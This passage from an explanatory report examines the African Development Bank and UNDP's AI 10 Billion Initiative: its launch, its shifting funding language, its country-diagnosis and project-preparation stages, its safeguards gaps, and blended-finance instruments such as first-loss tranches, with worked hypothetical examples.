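# The AI 10 Billion Initiative of the African Development Bank and UNDP

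## What the initiative is and what began in October 2026

The AI 10 Billion Initiative is a partnership between the African Development Bank (AfDB) and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) that aims to raise up to $10 billion for artificial intelligence in Africa by 2035. The two institutions launched it at a conference in Nairobi in February 2026. In October 2026 they announced a move "from launch to delivery", starting in five countries and expanding to twenty by the end of 2027. They want the money to go to things AI depends on, such as electricity, data and skills, and to the farms, firms and clinics that might use it.

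The reasoning behind the initiative comes from *Africa's AI Productivity Gain*, a report that the consultancy Bazara Tech produced for the Bank in 2025. The report projects that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035, and argues that five "enablers" must improve together: data, computing power, skills, trust and capital. The initiative aims to raise capital and spend it largely on the other four.

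The AI 10 Billion Initiative is easy to confuse with a separate plan of the same size. In November 2026, the Bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed a $10 billion Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund as the anchor of a wider $50 billion effort, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*.

### The partners and what each brings

The AfDB is a development finance institution (DFI), a publicly owned bank or fund that lends to or invests in development projects. It has its headquarters in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, offices in 44 African countries, and 54 African states as regional members. Strictly, the partner is the African Development Bank Group, which comprises the Bank, the African Development Fund and the Nigeria Trust Fund. In its October announcement, UNDP (2026) lists the Bank Group's contributions as the evidence base (meaning the 2025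 report), financing, and its relationships with member governments.

UNDP is the United Nations' main development organisation and helps governments in 170 countries design and run projects. It offers the initiative staff on the ground, as well as technical expertise through its AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome. Both partners talk about financing, but only the Bank has a lending business.

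Two more terms recur in the partners' publications. Mobilising money means bringing it in from other parties for a project, rather than spending one's own. Blended finance combines public or charitable money with private money on terms that make the private investment less risky.

Suppose, for example, that a data centre costs $100 million. The Bank lends $30 million, a foundation puts in $10 million and agrees to take the first losses, and private investors, reassured by that protection, supply the remaining $60 million. The foundation's money makes the deal blended finance. The Bank can claim to have helped mobilise some or all of the other $70 million. A press release about a "$100 million investment" would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how much the Bank had lent.

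Real announcements often do not separate an institution's own money from other people's. *Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Investment in Emerging Markets* (2026) describes its publisher, IFC, the World Bank Group's arm for private-sector investment, as having committed a record $71.7 billion to companies and financial institutions in fiscal 2025 while mobilising private capital. That description does not split the figure into IFC's own money and money from others.

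### Italy and the AI Hub

Italy features heavily in the initiative because of the AI Hub. Italy held the 2024 presidency of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. That year the Italian government and UNDP designed the Hub with African partners, and the G7 leaders endorsed it at their summit in Borgo Egnazia, according to UNDP's *The G7 endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development officially opens in Rome* (2025). OECD.AI's entry *AI Hub for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists the fairly general aims that the leaders' declaration set for the Hub: to enable partnerships that support local AI ecosystems, strengthen countries' capacity to use AI for development, and complement existing donor efforts.

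The AI Hub for Sustainable Development opened on 20 June 2025. Italy's Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy backs it and UNDP runs it. Its work follows the Mattei Plan, a €5 billion Italian government programme for economic and political partnerships with African countries. UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025) lists the plan's 14 African partner countries at the time as Algeria, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritania, Morocco, Mozambique, the Republic of the Congo, Senegal, Tanzania and Tunisia.

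In practice the Hub connects African AI companies with computing power, mentors and foreign partners. On opening day it announced 25 partnerships and a six-month programme that gives cloud-computing credits and advice to African ventures that already have a working product. A year later African AI companies signed seven agreements with Italian and European industry at a Hub event, according to *Seven African-European AI Partnerships Signed in Bologna Under G7-Endorsed AI Hub* (Whitehead, 2026). At the opening, UNDP named the AfDB as one of the Hub's leading collaborators and as an anchor partner of a programme to build AI infrastructure in Africa. By October 2026 UNDP was describing the Bank as a member of the Hub.

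Ambitious targets are common around the Hub. Before it opened, Adolfo Urso, the Italian minister responsible, said it aimed to support around 500,000 local startups over three years. Eight months later, the Hub and its partners announced free computing time for 130 innovators. This is only one of several programmes, and computing time is more expensive to provide than some other kinds of support, such as a website. Still, the gap between the two figures is relevant when judging larger targets.

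### The launch in Nairobi, February 2026

The governments of Kenya and Italy hosted the Nairobi AI Forum with UNDP on 9 and 10 February 2026. Attendance was "more than 500" according to the closing press release and 650 according to a later report. The AI 10 Billion Initiative was one of four major announcements at the forum.

The Embassy of Italy in Kenya's later report, *Nairobi AI Forum 2026*, lists the initiative with "Co-Design Launch" in brackets. The embassy's closing press release, *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026), uses the same phrase and says that UNDP and the Hub, working with the Bank and private-sector partners, "initiated co-design" of the initiative, meaning that the partners began designing it.

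AfDB's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* uses firmer wording than the forum's release. It describes a "co-designed partnership" that the two institutions "have launched", which suggests the design was finished. That text was in circulation by 24 February, when Onyeagoro (2026) carried it in *AfDB and UNDP Launch $10 Billion Initiative to Drive AI Adoption*. The forum's wording probably describes the initiative's status at the time more accurately, because two weeks is little time to design a $10 billion programme and the Bank's release adds no budget, country list or fund structure to what the forum's release contained.

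By then, the partners had settled on a ceiling of $10 billion, a horizon of 2035 and two lead institutions, and they had a report to justify the effort. They also had a broad idea of where the money should go. The forum's release mentions finance for AI entrepreneurs, from early proof-of-concept work to equity and loans, as well as core data infrastructure, technical help with AI policy, and regional "data embassies". A data embassy is usually a data centre in one country that holds another country's data under the owner's laws.

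The Bank had not settled who would pay. It announced a roadshow "over the next 10 months" to engage governments, companies and development partners and to "forge new partnerships", which suggests it was still looking for partners. No one named the private partners said to be helping with the design. The forum's release does not list Harmonic Innovation Group, an Italian firm, as a partner in the initiative, although it quotes the firm's chief executive, Emanuele Spampinato, directly after the paragraph on AI 10 Billion. His quotation is about Harmonic's own accelerator for African startups.

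Some of the other announcements in Nairobi were much more definite. The Hub and the Italian computing centre Cineca, with credits from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, allocated 1.5 million GPU-hours to those 130 innovators (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the chip on which most AI models run). Harmonic announced a venture platform with an initial €50 million. Both commitments had an identifiable provider and amount, whereas AI 10 Billion had a far larger amount but no identifiable provider.

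### The mission to Abidjan, October 2026

The next public step came eight months later, when a UNDP delegation visited the Bank's headquarters in Abidjan from 5 to 7 October 2026. Keyzom Ngodup Massally, director of the AI Hub, led the delegation together with UNDP's Platform for Investment and Technical Assistance. The Bank's leads were Solomon Quaynor, vice-president for private sector, infrastructure and industrialisation, and Nicholas Williams, manager of its information and communication technology division, who had spoken by video at the Nairobi launch.

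UNDP published its account on 12 October. The Bank's version appeared in French two days later, in allAfrica's *La Banque africaine de développement et le PNUD accélèrent l'initiative* (2026), and is nearly the same in content. The initiative will work in three stages in each country: carrying out a single analysis of where AI could raise productivity, finding projects and preparing them until they are ready for finance, and bringing together governments, investors and Africa's regional economic communities in a "partnership investment platform". The partners will start with five countries and extend to twenty by the end of 2027. They invite governments, other development finance institutions, private investors and philanthropies to join.

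The first thing the initiative will deliver in a country is a study. Neither text reports a loan, a grant or an approved project. As far as the partners have announced, the mission produced a working method and a timetable. That is real progress since February, when neither existed, but several steps remain before money reaches a clinic or a data centre.

February's announcements were mostly about building an AI industry, with startups, data infrastructure and Africa as a hub of innovation. By October the emphasis had also shifted, to productivity in ordinary work. UNDP's examples are voice advice for farmers in their own languages, payment and credit tools for market traders, quality and maintenance systems in factories, and decision support for staff in primary health facilities. Quaynor called productivity the measure by which the Bank "judges the promise of artificial intelligence". The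 jobs figure fell from 40 or 45 million in February to 25 million in October.

Both releases also mention the Africa Accelerator for Digital Public Infrastructure, a programme already under way. Digital public infrastructure means shared systems, such as digital identity, payments and data exchange, on which services are built. The partners present the Abidjan mission as a follow-up to both that programme and the Nairobi launch. They do not explain how the accelerator and the initiative connect, or whether money for one counts towards the other.

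### Ten billion dollars, or one billion a year

The partners have now described the money in four texts, and no two of them use quite the same words.

| Date (2026) | Source | The sum | What the partners will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Embassy of Italy in Kenya | up to $10 billion | "anticipates mobilizing phased commitments" |
| By 24 February | AfDB | up to $10 billion by 2035 | "seeks to mobilise" |
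| 12 October | UNDP | $1 billion a year over the next decade | "orchestrating" |
| 14 October | allAfrica (the Bank's French text) | $1 billion a year over the next decade | "en mobilisant" (by mobilising) |

The totals roughly match. Ten years at $1 billion a year is $10 billion, but a decade that starts in October 2026 ends in October 2036. If 2027 is the first full year, the annual rate would yield $9 billion over the nine years to the original deadline at the end of 2035. The discrepancy is small and most likely unintentional.

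The disappearance of "up to" is more interesting. "Up to $10 billion" is a ceiling, so an initiative that raised $200 million would still be consistent with it. Outsiders could check a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of 2027 and every year after that, provided the partners publish what they count.

It is hard to tell what the partnership would count as money it had "orchestrated", partly because the word has no established meaning among development banks. "Mobilised" does, though the banks disagree about how to measure it. The partnership could fairly claim to have orchestrated money that governments and DFIs were going to spend on electricity or digital services anyway, as long as it persuaded them to coordinate that spending. UNDP gives some support to this reading in its release, where it argues that capital for energy, data and skills "already exists" across governments, DFIs and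 private investors, and needs "a shared focus".

The same inconsistency appears in the one quotation the two releases share. In UNDP's English version, Quaynor promises to "align public and private capital" behind the goal of productivity, while the Bank's French version uses "nous mobiliserons" ("we will mobilise"). This may just be a translator's choice, but a reader of the French text would expect more new money than a reader of the English one.

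On either wording, the initiative is not a fund with money in it. An ordinary fund is a legal entity with a manager and investors who have signed commitments to it, and it can begin investing at its first close, when it has enough of those commitments. The partners have announced none of these. The table lists only what they hope or intend to do, and in October they were still inviting funders to join. The investment platform in the third stage also sounds more like a way to match projects with funding than a fund, since UNDP describes it as bringing governments and investors together.

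The Bank can lend to AI projects from its own resources, and "financing" is listed among its contributions, but neither October release gives an amount.

### What the partners have not disclosed

Neither October release names the five countries, and no later announcement appears to do so. They might come from the Hub's Mattei Plan countries, particularly Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt and Kenya, whose governments were leading collaborators at the Hub's opening, but that is only a guess. The Bank has relationships with all 54 of its regional members, and the partners have not tied their choice to Italy's list. That list had 14 countries in 2025, so a programme in twenty must include at least six others.

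The two releases also leave out the following:

- how much the Bank will commit from its own resources, and how much UNDP will, if anything
- which governments, DFIs, investors or philanthropies have pledged money, if any have
- who the private-sector partners are, although the Bank's French release still credits them with helping to design the initiative
- how the partners chose the first five countries, and how they will choose the next fifteen
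- what a country must have reached by the end of 2027 to count among the twenty (a finished analysis, a set of prepared projects, or a working investment platform)
- what counts towards the $1 billion a year, and who will do the counting
- what came of the roadshow, whose ten months run out around the end of December 2026

UNDP refers readers to a brief on what it calls the "AI 10 Billion Productivity Programme" for more detail, and the Bank's release links to the same document. The brief may contain some of the answers missing from the announcements, which are what most governments and investors will have seen.

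Since the launch, the Bank and the Hub have worked together on at least one other project. In September 2026, on the margins of the UN General Assembly in New York, they joined Google and Apolitical, a company that runs courses for governments, in launching free AI training for African public officials (allAfrica, *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training*, 2026). The training fits the initiative's aims because skills are one of the five enablers, but the October releases do not mention it as part of the programme. Neither institution appears to have announced a finished country analysis, a project or a funder since those releases.

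## From country diagnosis to projects ready for finance

The initiative's work in each country is to begin with what UNDP calls a "single country analysis". Development agencies often study the same country separately, and one shared analysis would spare a government the overlap and give lenders a common list of projects. In its French text, on allAfrica, the Bank makes a weaker commitment to an analysis "specific to each country".

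### What the country analysis would have to contain

The announcements don't set out a method, though both partners have done similar work before. For its productivity report, the African Development Bank (2025) scored every African country on five equally weighted pillars, one for each enabler, and compared the results with G20 economies. An index like this measures how far a country lags in data or computing power, but not which farms or factories would produce more if the country caught up. To work that out, analysts would also need to know the output per worker in each sector, which tasks AI could plausibly improve, and what stops people from using it now.

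UNDP's nearest precedent is in Malawi, where it and the government started a Digital Readiness Assessment in June 2024 with a workshop for companies, charities, academics and civil-society groups. The assessment covers six pillars, including digital public infrastructure. UNDP's *Malawi Launches First-Ever Digital Readiness Assessment to Guide Inclusive Digital Transformation* (2024) records that Moses Kunkuyu, the information minister, called it the foundation for a National Digital Strategy. AI 10 Billion needs projects rather than another strategy, so its analyses would have to end in a short list of projects, each with a rough cost, an estimate of the gain, and a ministry or company that wants it.

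The partners have not said who will do the work. Going by what each contributes, UNDP's country offices and the AI Hub would probably run the consultations while the Bank's economists supplied the sector figures. The Bank also agrees a strategy paper with each government, which sets the Bank's lending priorities there for several years. A project outside those priorities would struggle to get a loan, even with good analysis behind it.

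The country analyses also risk bias, because analysts who set out to find uses for AI will find some. In Uganda, UNDP is helping to prepare a fertiliser plant because imported fertiliser is expensive, according to UNDP's *Turning the climate finance tide in Africa* (2026). A farmer who can't afford fertiliser gains little from a phone service that recommends it. The analyses would be more convincing if they compared AI with the other things the same money could buy. The partners may not have time for that, since they have given themselves less than fifteen months to get from no countries to twenty.

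### The four country types

The Bank's report gives the analysts a starting point. It sorts Africa's 54 countries into four types using two axes, a capability score that presumably draws on the readiness index and a "market weight" that presumably reflects the size of a country's economy. A decision tree with four branches assigns each country a type, so the types need not match the four quadrants of a chart of the two axes.

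The French development agency, AFD (2026), sorts countries by AI potential into stages, with North America and parts of Europe and East Asia among the leaders at stage 4. More than 80% of countries fall into stages 2 and 3, so the scale gives little guidance on what any one of them should do first. The Bank's second axis helps because a large market with weak skills may need different investments from a small market with the same weakness.

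The Bank set national governments a first task based on their country's type, due by December 2026. The version of the list reproduced by the West African think tank WATHI has no task for Innovation Hubs.

| Type | First task | What the task involves |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Builders | Digital identity and basic cybersecurity working in at least half of districts | Building systems that most later services would rely on |
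| Scale Accelerators | At least one AI "sandbox" outside financial technology | Letting firms test products under a regulator's supervision |
| Catalytic Agents | Audits of national computing power and registers of AI risks | Finding out what the country already has and what could go wrong |
| Innovation Hubs | None listed | – |

The Bank also matched some outside help to the types. It asked development banks and donors to subsidise computing vouchers for Foundation Builders, and private firms to co-finance small data centres close to users in regions with Scale Accelerators. Innovation Hubs might first need growth capital for companies that already have a working product, but this is a guess based on the name.

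These types matter for choosing the first five countries. The partners could show results soonest where capability is already high. But the Bank warns that the continent will gain less if only eight or ten countries become ready for AI. That is an argument for starting early on Foundation Builders, where the first project may be an identity system without AI.

### From an idea to a board vote

Project preparation, the second stage, means the studies, design, legal work and financial structuring that make a project ready for lenders. For a loan to a government, the route at the AfDB runs roughly like this:

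1. A ministry proposes a project. Bank staff check it against the country strategy and write a short concept note.
2. Consultants carry out a feasibility study, testing whether people want the service, whether the technology works and what it would cost to build and run.
3. Lawyers and financial specialists settle who will own the system and its data, what mix of loans and grants will pay for it, and who bears the loss if it fails.
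4. The borrower assesses the environmental and social risks, and the Bank's safeguards staff review the assessment.
5. Bank staff appraise the whole package and negotiate terms with the government.
6. The Bank's executive directors, who represent its member countries, vote on it.

After the vote, the parties still have to sign the loan agreement, in many countries parliament has to ratify it, and the borrower has to meet any conditions before receiving the first payment.

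The World Bank follows a similar procedure. Its president, Ajay Banga, has said that approval took an average of 19 months when he arrived in 2023, and that his staff had cut this to 16 by late 2024. Infrastructure planners usually set aside 5 to 10% of the total investment for preparation. These time and cost figures come mainly from projects such as roads and power plants. An AI service needs less land and concrete, but the models that consultants tested in month four may be obsolete by the time the directors vote.

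Private projects do not need the parliamentary vote, but investors still want audited accounts, contracts and a financial model. In February the partners proposed both equity and loans. Equity suits the proof-of-concept stage better, because a company still testing whether its product works has no income to repay a loan with.

### PISTA

The October release mentions two existing UNDP programmes. The better established is the Platform for Investment Support and Technical Assistance (PISTA), which UNDP launched in June 2024 at its Rome centre for climate and energy, with funding from Italy's environment ministry. It helps governments fix rules that deter investors, pays for feasibility and safeguards work, and advises on deals with financiers. UNDP's *PISTA* lists the climate platform's fields as clean energy, climate-resilient farming, water and land, green infrastructure and green finance.

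In its first year PISTA arranged technical assistance grants for 16 projects in 16 African countries. Some examples in UNDP's *Financing the Green Transition* (2025) show what that means in practice:

- In Tunisia, PISTA and the Japanese government are supporting a feasibility study, tender documents and environmental standards for a waste-treatment scheme on the island of Djerba.
- In Ethiopia, it is helping to write the environmental and social rules for a $100 million fund that will back small firms.
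- In Zambia, it advised on the financing of a 60-megawatt solar plant and worked on its impact assessment.

UNDP added six projects in May 2026, in Angola, Côte d'Ivoire, Uganda, Senegal and Zanzibar, plus a farm-lending programme across Senegal, Uganda and Tanzania. That programme would build climate-risk analytics and insurance into the lending of three public development banks and reach about 38,000 farming clients over five years. It is probably PISTA's closest match to the data-driven tools envisaged under AI 10 Billion. In the same month, PISTA opened a separate window for small firms in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritania, the Republic of the Congo and Senegal (UNDP, 2026).

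PISTA's results are harder to establish. It aims to unlock more than $500 million, by 2027 according to one UNDP page and over four years from the 2024 launch according to another. Neither page gives PISTA's own budget or the total finance secured so far. The clearest result is the Zambian plant, where work began in May 2025. PISTA was then only eleven months old and two private companies were developing the plant, so PISTA can be credited with at most part of the outcome.

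PISTA's target also works out at only about $125 million a year, while AI 10 Billion promises $1 billion. Preparation work for the new initiative would need to bring in eight times PISTA's target, in a field where PISTA has little experience.

### The Africa Accelerator for Digital Public Infrastructure

UNDP launched the second programme, AA4DPI, in New York on 26 June, less than four months before the October release cited it, without announcing a budget (UNDP, 2026). The programme helps governments plan and finance shared digital systems. None of the African Union's 55 member states has digital identity, payments and data exchange all fully working, and only three have two of them active, according to UNDP's *Digital Public Infrastructure in Africa* (2026).

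The accelerator's work has three stages, which UNDP's *Digital public infrastructure in Africa* calls "diagnose and design", "scale and connect" and "implement and build". The first covers readiness assessments, national roadmaps and priority uses. AI 10 Billion proposes a similar country analysis, so a government in both programmes could receive two diagnoses from UNDP unless someone merges them.

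The accelerator's main public activity so far has been a study tour. UNDP (2026) reported that officials from Ethiopia, Malawi, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Zambia spent two weeks in India, ending in early September 2026, looking at identity, payment and farm-information systems. Nothing in the announcements indicates that these are the initiative's five unnamed starting countries, and only Ethiopia is also among the AI Hub's 14 partner countries. A study tour may well be worthwhile, but much more work is needed to develop a project that a bank could finance.

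### A hypothetical: voice advice for farmers

Suppose the agriculture ministry of a Foundation Builder country wants a phone line that answers farmers' questions in two local languages. The line would cost $12 million to build and would serve 500,000 farmers. Every figure in this example is invented, but the durations and costs are in line with the ranges above.

| Step | Months | Cost | Who pays | Where it could stall |
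|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country analysis | 6 | $400,000 | UNDP and the Bank | No ministry wants to run the service |
| Concept note | 3 | $60,000 | UNDP | The Bank's country strategy leaves no room for it |
| Feasibility study, with a trial over one growing season | 8 | $450,000 | A preparation grant | The software misunderstands one of the languages |
| Legal and financial structure | 4 | $150,000 | The same grant | The finance ministry refuses to cover running costs |
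| Safeguards review | Alongside the legal work | $140,000 | The same grant | Nobody has agreed who answers for bad advice |
| Appraisal, negotiation and vote | 5 | Staff time | The Bank | The government has too much debt to borrow more |

Preparation after the country analysis comes to $800,000, just under 7% of the cost of building the service. PISTA might supply the grant if the service counted as climate-resilient farming. AA4DPI could help if the service had to connect to a farmer registry or a payment system. The ministry would also need help with data in languages that have few digital resources, and a UNDP job advertisement on Impactpool describes a Local Language Accelerator that does this kind of work.

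Running costs look like the most serious obstacle. A development loan would pay for building the service, but running it would then take, say, $1.5 million a year, or $3 a farmer, for calls, computing and agronomists who check the answers. If farmers won't pay this, the government must do so every year, even after the donors have left. For this reason, UNDP's advice that finance ministries should be central decision-makers on digital infrastructure makes sense.

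If the analysis starts in January 2027, the Bank's directors would vote at about the beginning of March 2029. Projects already in the Bank's pipeline could move faster, but a new idea from a country analysis is unlikely to be funded by the end of 2027. "Twenty countries" by that date therefore probably means twenty analyses at some stage of completion.

### Too few projects, or money that costs too much?

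UNDP puts so much effort into preparation because, it argues, Africa lacks fundable projects more than it lacks money. In its policy paper on digital infrastructure, UNDP calls the binding constraint "the readiness of fundable proposals, not the availability of capital", and points to financing already available from the AfDB, the World Bank, the Islamic Development Bank and individual donor countries. UNDP makes the same argument about small firms working on climate, many of which have customers but no financial model or paperwork to show an investor. In a 2020 study of African infrastructure that supports this view, McKinsey found that 80% of projects fail at the feasibility and business-plan stage.

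This evidence is weaker than it looks. UNDP runs preparation programmes, so it has an interest in the diagnosis, and the summary of its policy paper doesn't say how much money lenders have available but can't lend. McKinsey's 80% includes bad ideas that a feasibility study should reject. UNDP also observes that only about 4% of global climate finance reached Africa in 2023, but the share could be just as low if projects were ready and loans were too expensive.

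The rival explanation is that lenders overestimate the risk of African projects and charge too much as a result. UNDP itself made this case in a 2023 study of sovereign credit ratings, which estimated that less subjective ratings could save African countries up to $74.5 billion in excess interest and lost lending. UNDP's *A PARTNER OF CHOICE IN AFRICA* lists a credit-rating platform among its joint efforts with the African Union. Moody's has found that infrastructure loans in Africa default less often than those in Latin America or Eastern Europe. But that comparison covers only the loans that cautious lenders agreed to make, and the projects they turned down might have done worse.

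PISTA's own portfolio gives the rival explanation some support. In Dakar, PISTA is backing a plan to replace 4,000 diesel taxis with electric ones, using risk-sharing to get long-term credit to drivers and small operators. Better documents alone wouldn't get them that credit.

The two explanations also overlap, because whether a project is fundable depends partly on the interest rate. Suppose a private company builds part of the hypothetical voice service with a seven-year loan of $4 million. It would repay about $770,000 a year at 8% interest and about $1.1 million at 20%. If the service earns $900,000 a year after running costs, the company can cover the repayments at 8% but not at 20%, even with the same excellent feasibility study.

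Preparation is probably the bigger constraint for public systems in countries that can still get cheap loans or grants, because money is available but ministries have too few people who can put a proposal together. For private AI companies and governments already deep in debt, the cost of capital probably matters more. UNDP partly concedes this, saying that grants and below-market loans remain essential in high-debt countries. At the AA4DPI launch, its Africa director, Ahunna Eziakonwa, blamed both a lack of "structural financing" and a lack of investment-ready projects. PISTA's 22 projects will be a better test. If most finish preparation but can't find a lender at a rate they can afford, the shortage of projects was not the main problem.

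### Safeguards, disclosure and complaints

Projects that the AfDB finances must follow its Integrated Safeguards System, whose current version took effect in 2024. The system's ten operational safeguards cover risk assessment, labour, pollution, community health and safety, land and resettlement, biodiversity, vulnerable groups, cultural heritage, lending through other financial institutions, and consultation and disclosure. The Bank's rules call for the environmental and social assessment to be published 120 days before the board votes on a high-risk public project, and 60 days before it votes on a high-risk private project.

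None of the ten safeguards is specifically about AI, personal data or automated decisions. The system works well for a data centre, which uses land, water and power, but badly for a voice service that advises farmers. Because the voice service displaces nobody and pollutes nothing, Bank staff would probably rate it as low or moderate risk, even though a wrong pesticide dose could reach thousands of farms in a week. No standard requires a reviewer to ask whether the advice is accurate or whether women can get it, though a determined reviewer could raise both questions under the general duty to assess social risks or the safeguard on vulnerable groups. Access is a practical concern because women in sub-Saharan Africa are 29% less likely than men to use mobile internet.

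People who believe a Bank project has harmed them can complain to its Independent Recourse Mechanism, which can mediate the dispute or investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies. The gap in the safeguards also limits these investigations, because an investigator can't find that the Bank broke a rule on AI if no such rule exists. UNDP has its own social and environmental standards and a separate compliance unit for the projects it supports.

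The Universal DPI Safeguards Framework, which UNDP and the UN's technology office helped to produce in 2024, gives more specific guidance for digital systems. It recommends privacy by design and independent oversight from the first plans to daily operation, but governments can ignore it. In *The political economy of digital public infrastructure in Africa*, Musoni, an analyst at the think tank ECDPM, asks more broadly who benefits from the push to build these systems.

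National law has sometimes been stronger. Kenya's High Court halted the rollout of Huduma Namba, a national digital identity scheme, because the government had not completed the data protection assessment that the law required. UNDP cites the case as a lesson in building trust early, since the correction was expensive and politically damaging. The ruling depended on Kenya having a data protection law and a court willing to enforce it, and some of the twenty countries may have neither.

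The Bank's safeguards and complaints office cover the projects the Bank finances, not everything under AI 10 Billion. If a foundation or a private investor found a project through the investment platform and paid for it alone, a farmer with a complaint might have no recourse to the Bank. The partners could make the Bank's safeguards a condition for every project on the platform, but their October announcements do not mention such a condition.

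## How one billion dollars a year would be raised and counted

The third stage, the "partnership investment platform", is meant to fund projects once their studies and contracts are in order. The regional economic communities invited to it, blocs such as ECOWAS in West Africa, matter for projects too big for one country. For instance, the Bank's 2025 report proposes one data embassy for each of the more capable blocs.

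### The partnership investment platform

The October announcements do not explain how the platform will operate. On most platforms of this kind, a government presents its prepared projects, each investor chooses the part that suits it, a small secretariat tracks each investor's pledge, and the platform holds no money. This saves time because a ministry doesn't have to approach each funder separately, and a cautious investor may be more willing to sign if a development bank is already involved.

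UNDP and the UN Capital Development Fund (UNCDF) are working with China Development Bank on a separate plan to finance African companies, which gives some idea of the roles the platform would need to fill. As UNDP describes it, the Chinese bank would supply large-scale capital, UNDP would provide technical help, and UNCDF would take on some of the risk in early deals so that commercial lenders follow. The AfDB and UNDP could fill the first two roles in AI 10 Billion, but they have not said who would take the risk that commercial investors won't.

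### Whose money it could be

The $1 billion a year that UNDP talks of "orchestrating" could come from at least five sources.

The Bank's own lending would be the easiest to check, because its board votes on each investment and the Bank announces the result. In WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost*, Nicholas Williams of the Bank says the Bank is "ready to release investment" for the actions in its 2025 report, but he gives no amount.

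Government budgets are the least strictly defined source, because the partners could count existing spending on electricity, schools and digital services. A single large power station can cost $1 billion, as much as the initiative would raise in a year.

Other DFIs, such as the World Bank or France's Proparco, have their own programmes, so the same loan could appear in both their totals and AI 10 Billion's. Private investors could buy shares in companies or lend to them. Philanthropies usually have less to give, but they can accept losses that a pension fund can't, so they could fill the missing role.

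### Who bears the loss

These sources differ in how much they can afford to lose, and each financing instrument puts the loss in a different place.

A **sovereign loan** from the Bank goes to a government, which must repay it whether or not the project works. If farmers ignore a new advice line, taxpayers still owe the money. The Bank loses money only if the government stops paying, and governments in trouble usually pay development banks before other creditors.

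A **concessional loan** creates the same obligation on easier terms. Donors pay for the easier terms, but taxpayers in the borrowing country still carry the project's risk. The Bank Group makes most of these loans through the African Development Fund, which lends to 37 low-income countries. According to Semafor's *AfDB raises record $11 billion for key fund* (2025), donors pledged a record $11 billion to the fund in December 2025, and 19 of the 23 African countries that contributed did so for the first time.

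That discount can be large. Take the hypothetical $12 million advice line from the previous section. Over 20 years at 8% interest, the government would repay about $1.2 million a year. Over 30 years at 1%, it would repay about $465,000. (Both sets of terms are invented.)

**Equity** means buying a share of a company. The investor shares the profit if the company does well, but if it fails, the investor loses the stake and is owed nothing. Equity can't pay for a public clinic, which has no shares to sell.

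TOSSD, an international system for recording development finance, defines a **guarantee** as a promise to pay a lender part or all of what it is owed if the borrower doesn't. If the Bank guarantees 70% of a $10 million commercial loan and the borrower defaults before repaying anything, the Bank pays the lender $7 million and the lender loses $3 million. Some guarantors require the government to reimburse them, in which case taxpayers cover the guarantor's payment.

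A **first-loss tranche** is the part of a fund that absorbs losses before the other investors lose anything. A donor or development finance institution (DFI) usually holds it. The tranche is meant to attract investors to the rest of the fund, which is called the senior part.

### The proposed $4 billion fund

The Bank's 2025 report proposed this kind of protection. It called on DFIs and donors to create an Africa AI Growth and Innovation Fund and reach a first close of $4 billion by December 2026, with "20% first-loss guarantees". It listed a funding shortfall as one of the main risks to its plan, and the first close as the remedy.

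The table shows the cover's effect if it were a junior tranche of $800 million and senior investors supplied the other $3.2 billion. The last column shows what senior investors would lose if everyone in the fund shared losses equally instead.

| Loss across the fund | Junior tranche loses | Senior investors lose | Senior loss without the cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million (15%) | $600 million | nothing | $480 million |
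| $800 million (20%) | $800 million | nothing | $640 million |
| $1.2 billion (30%) | $800 million | $400 million (12.5%) | $960 million |

The cover makes moderate losses disappear for senior investors and makes severe ones bearable. (A true guarantee would work slightly differently. If senior investors put in the full $4 billion and a guarantor promised to cover the first $800 million of losses, a $1.2 billion loss would still cost them $400 million, but that would be 10% of their money.)

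The holder of the junior tranche bears most of the cost of this protection. Suppose investors think there is a 70% chance that the fund loses nothing, a 20% chance that it loses $600 million and a 10% chance that it loses $1.2 billion. Senior investors would expect to lose $40 million, or 1.25% of their money, while the junior holder would expect to lose $200 million, a quarter of what it put in. No commercial investor would accept that without a very high return, so the junior tranche would have to be funded by donors or by DFIs acting on their behalf.

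The donors' $200 million is good value if the cover brings $3.2 billion to companies that couldn't otherwise have raised it. If half of the senior investors would have invested anyway, part of the subsidy goes to people who didn't need it. The cover can also make a fund's manager less careful, since early mistakes cost the senior investors nothing. Donors can limit this by making the manager invest some of its own money in the junior tranche.

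As of early December 2026, the fund does not appear to exist. No one seems to have announced a manager, a legal entity or an investor, and the report's deadline is less than four weeks away. The partners may have merged the idea into AI 10 Billion, which they launched eight months after the date on the report, but neither has said so.

Raising this much money was always going to be difficult. By the report's own count, African startups working on or close to AI had raised a little over $500 million in the roughly four years since 2021, and the first close would have been about eight times that total. Existing funds are far smaller. Enza Capital, a Nairobi investment firm, reached a first close of about $21 million in November 2026 for an AI fund with a $60 million target (Whitehead, 2026, *Enza Capital Reaches $21m First Close for AI Africa Fund*). LoftyInc Capital closed a general technology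 fund at just over $60 million in December, with money from development finance institutions, pension funds and family offices (allAfrica, 2026). A fund that also paid for data centres could spend much more than these two, but it would need different kinds of investors.

### Saviu II and Breega

The Bank used first-loss tranches in two venture capital funds in 2026. Neither is an AI fund, and the Bank has not presented either as part of AI 10 Billion.

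Saviu II invests in young technology companies, mostly in French-speaking West and Central Africa. Around the end of February, the Bank approved €6.5 million for the fund, with €4.5 million as equity and €2 million as first-loss cover "on behalf of the European Commission" (African Development Bank, 2026). The Commission's money comes through Boost Africa, a programme the Bank developed with the European Investment Bank (EIB). Launch Base Africa's *AfDB Backs Francophone Tech With $7.6m Bet on Saviu II* gives the fund's target as €30 million to €50 million, which it plans to invest in around 20 companies. One of them, the Senegalese firm Rubyx, helps lenders score small businesses for credit, which is similar to the credit tools on UNDP's list of examples.

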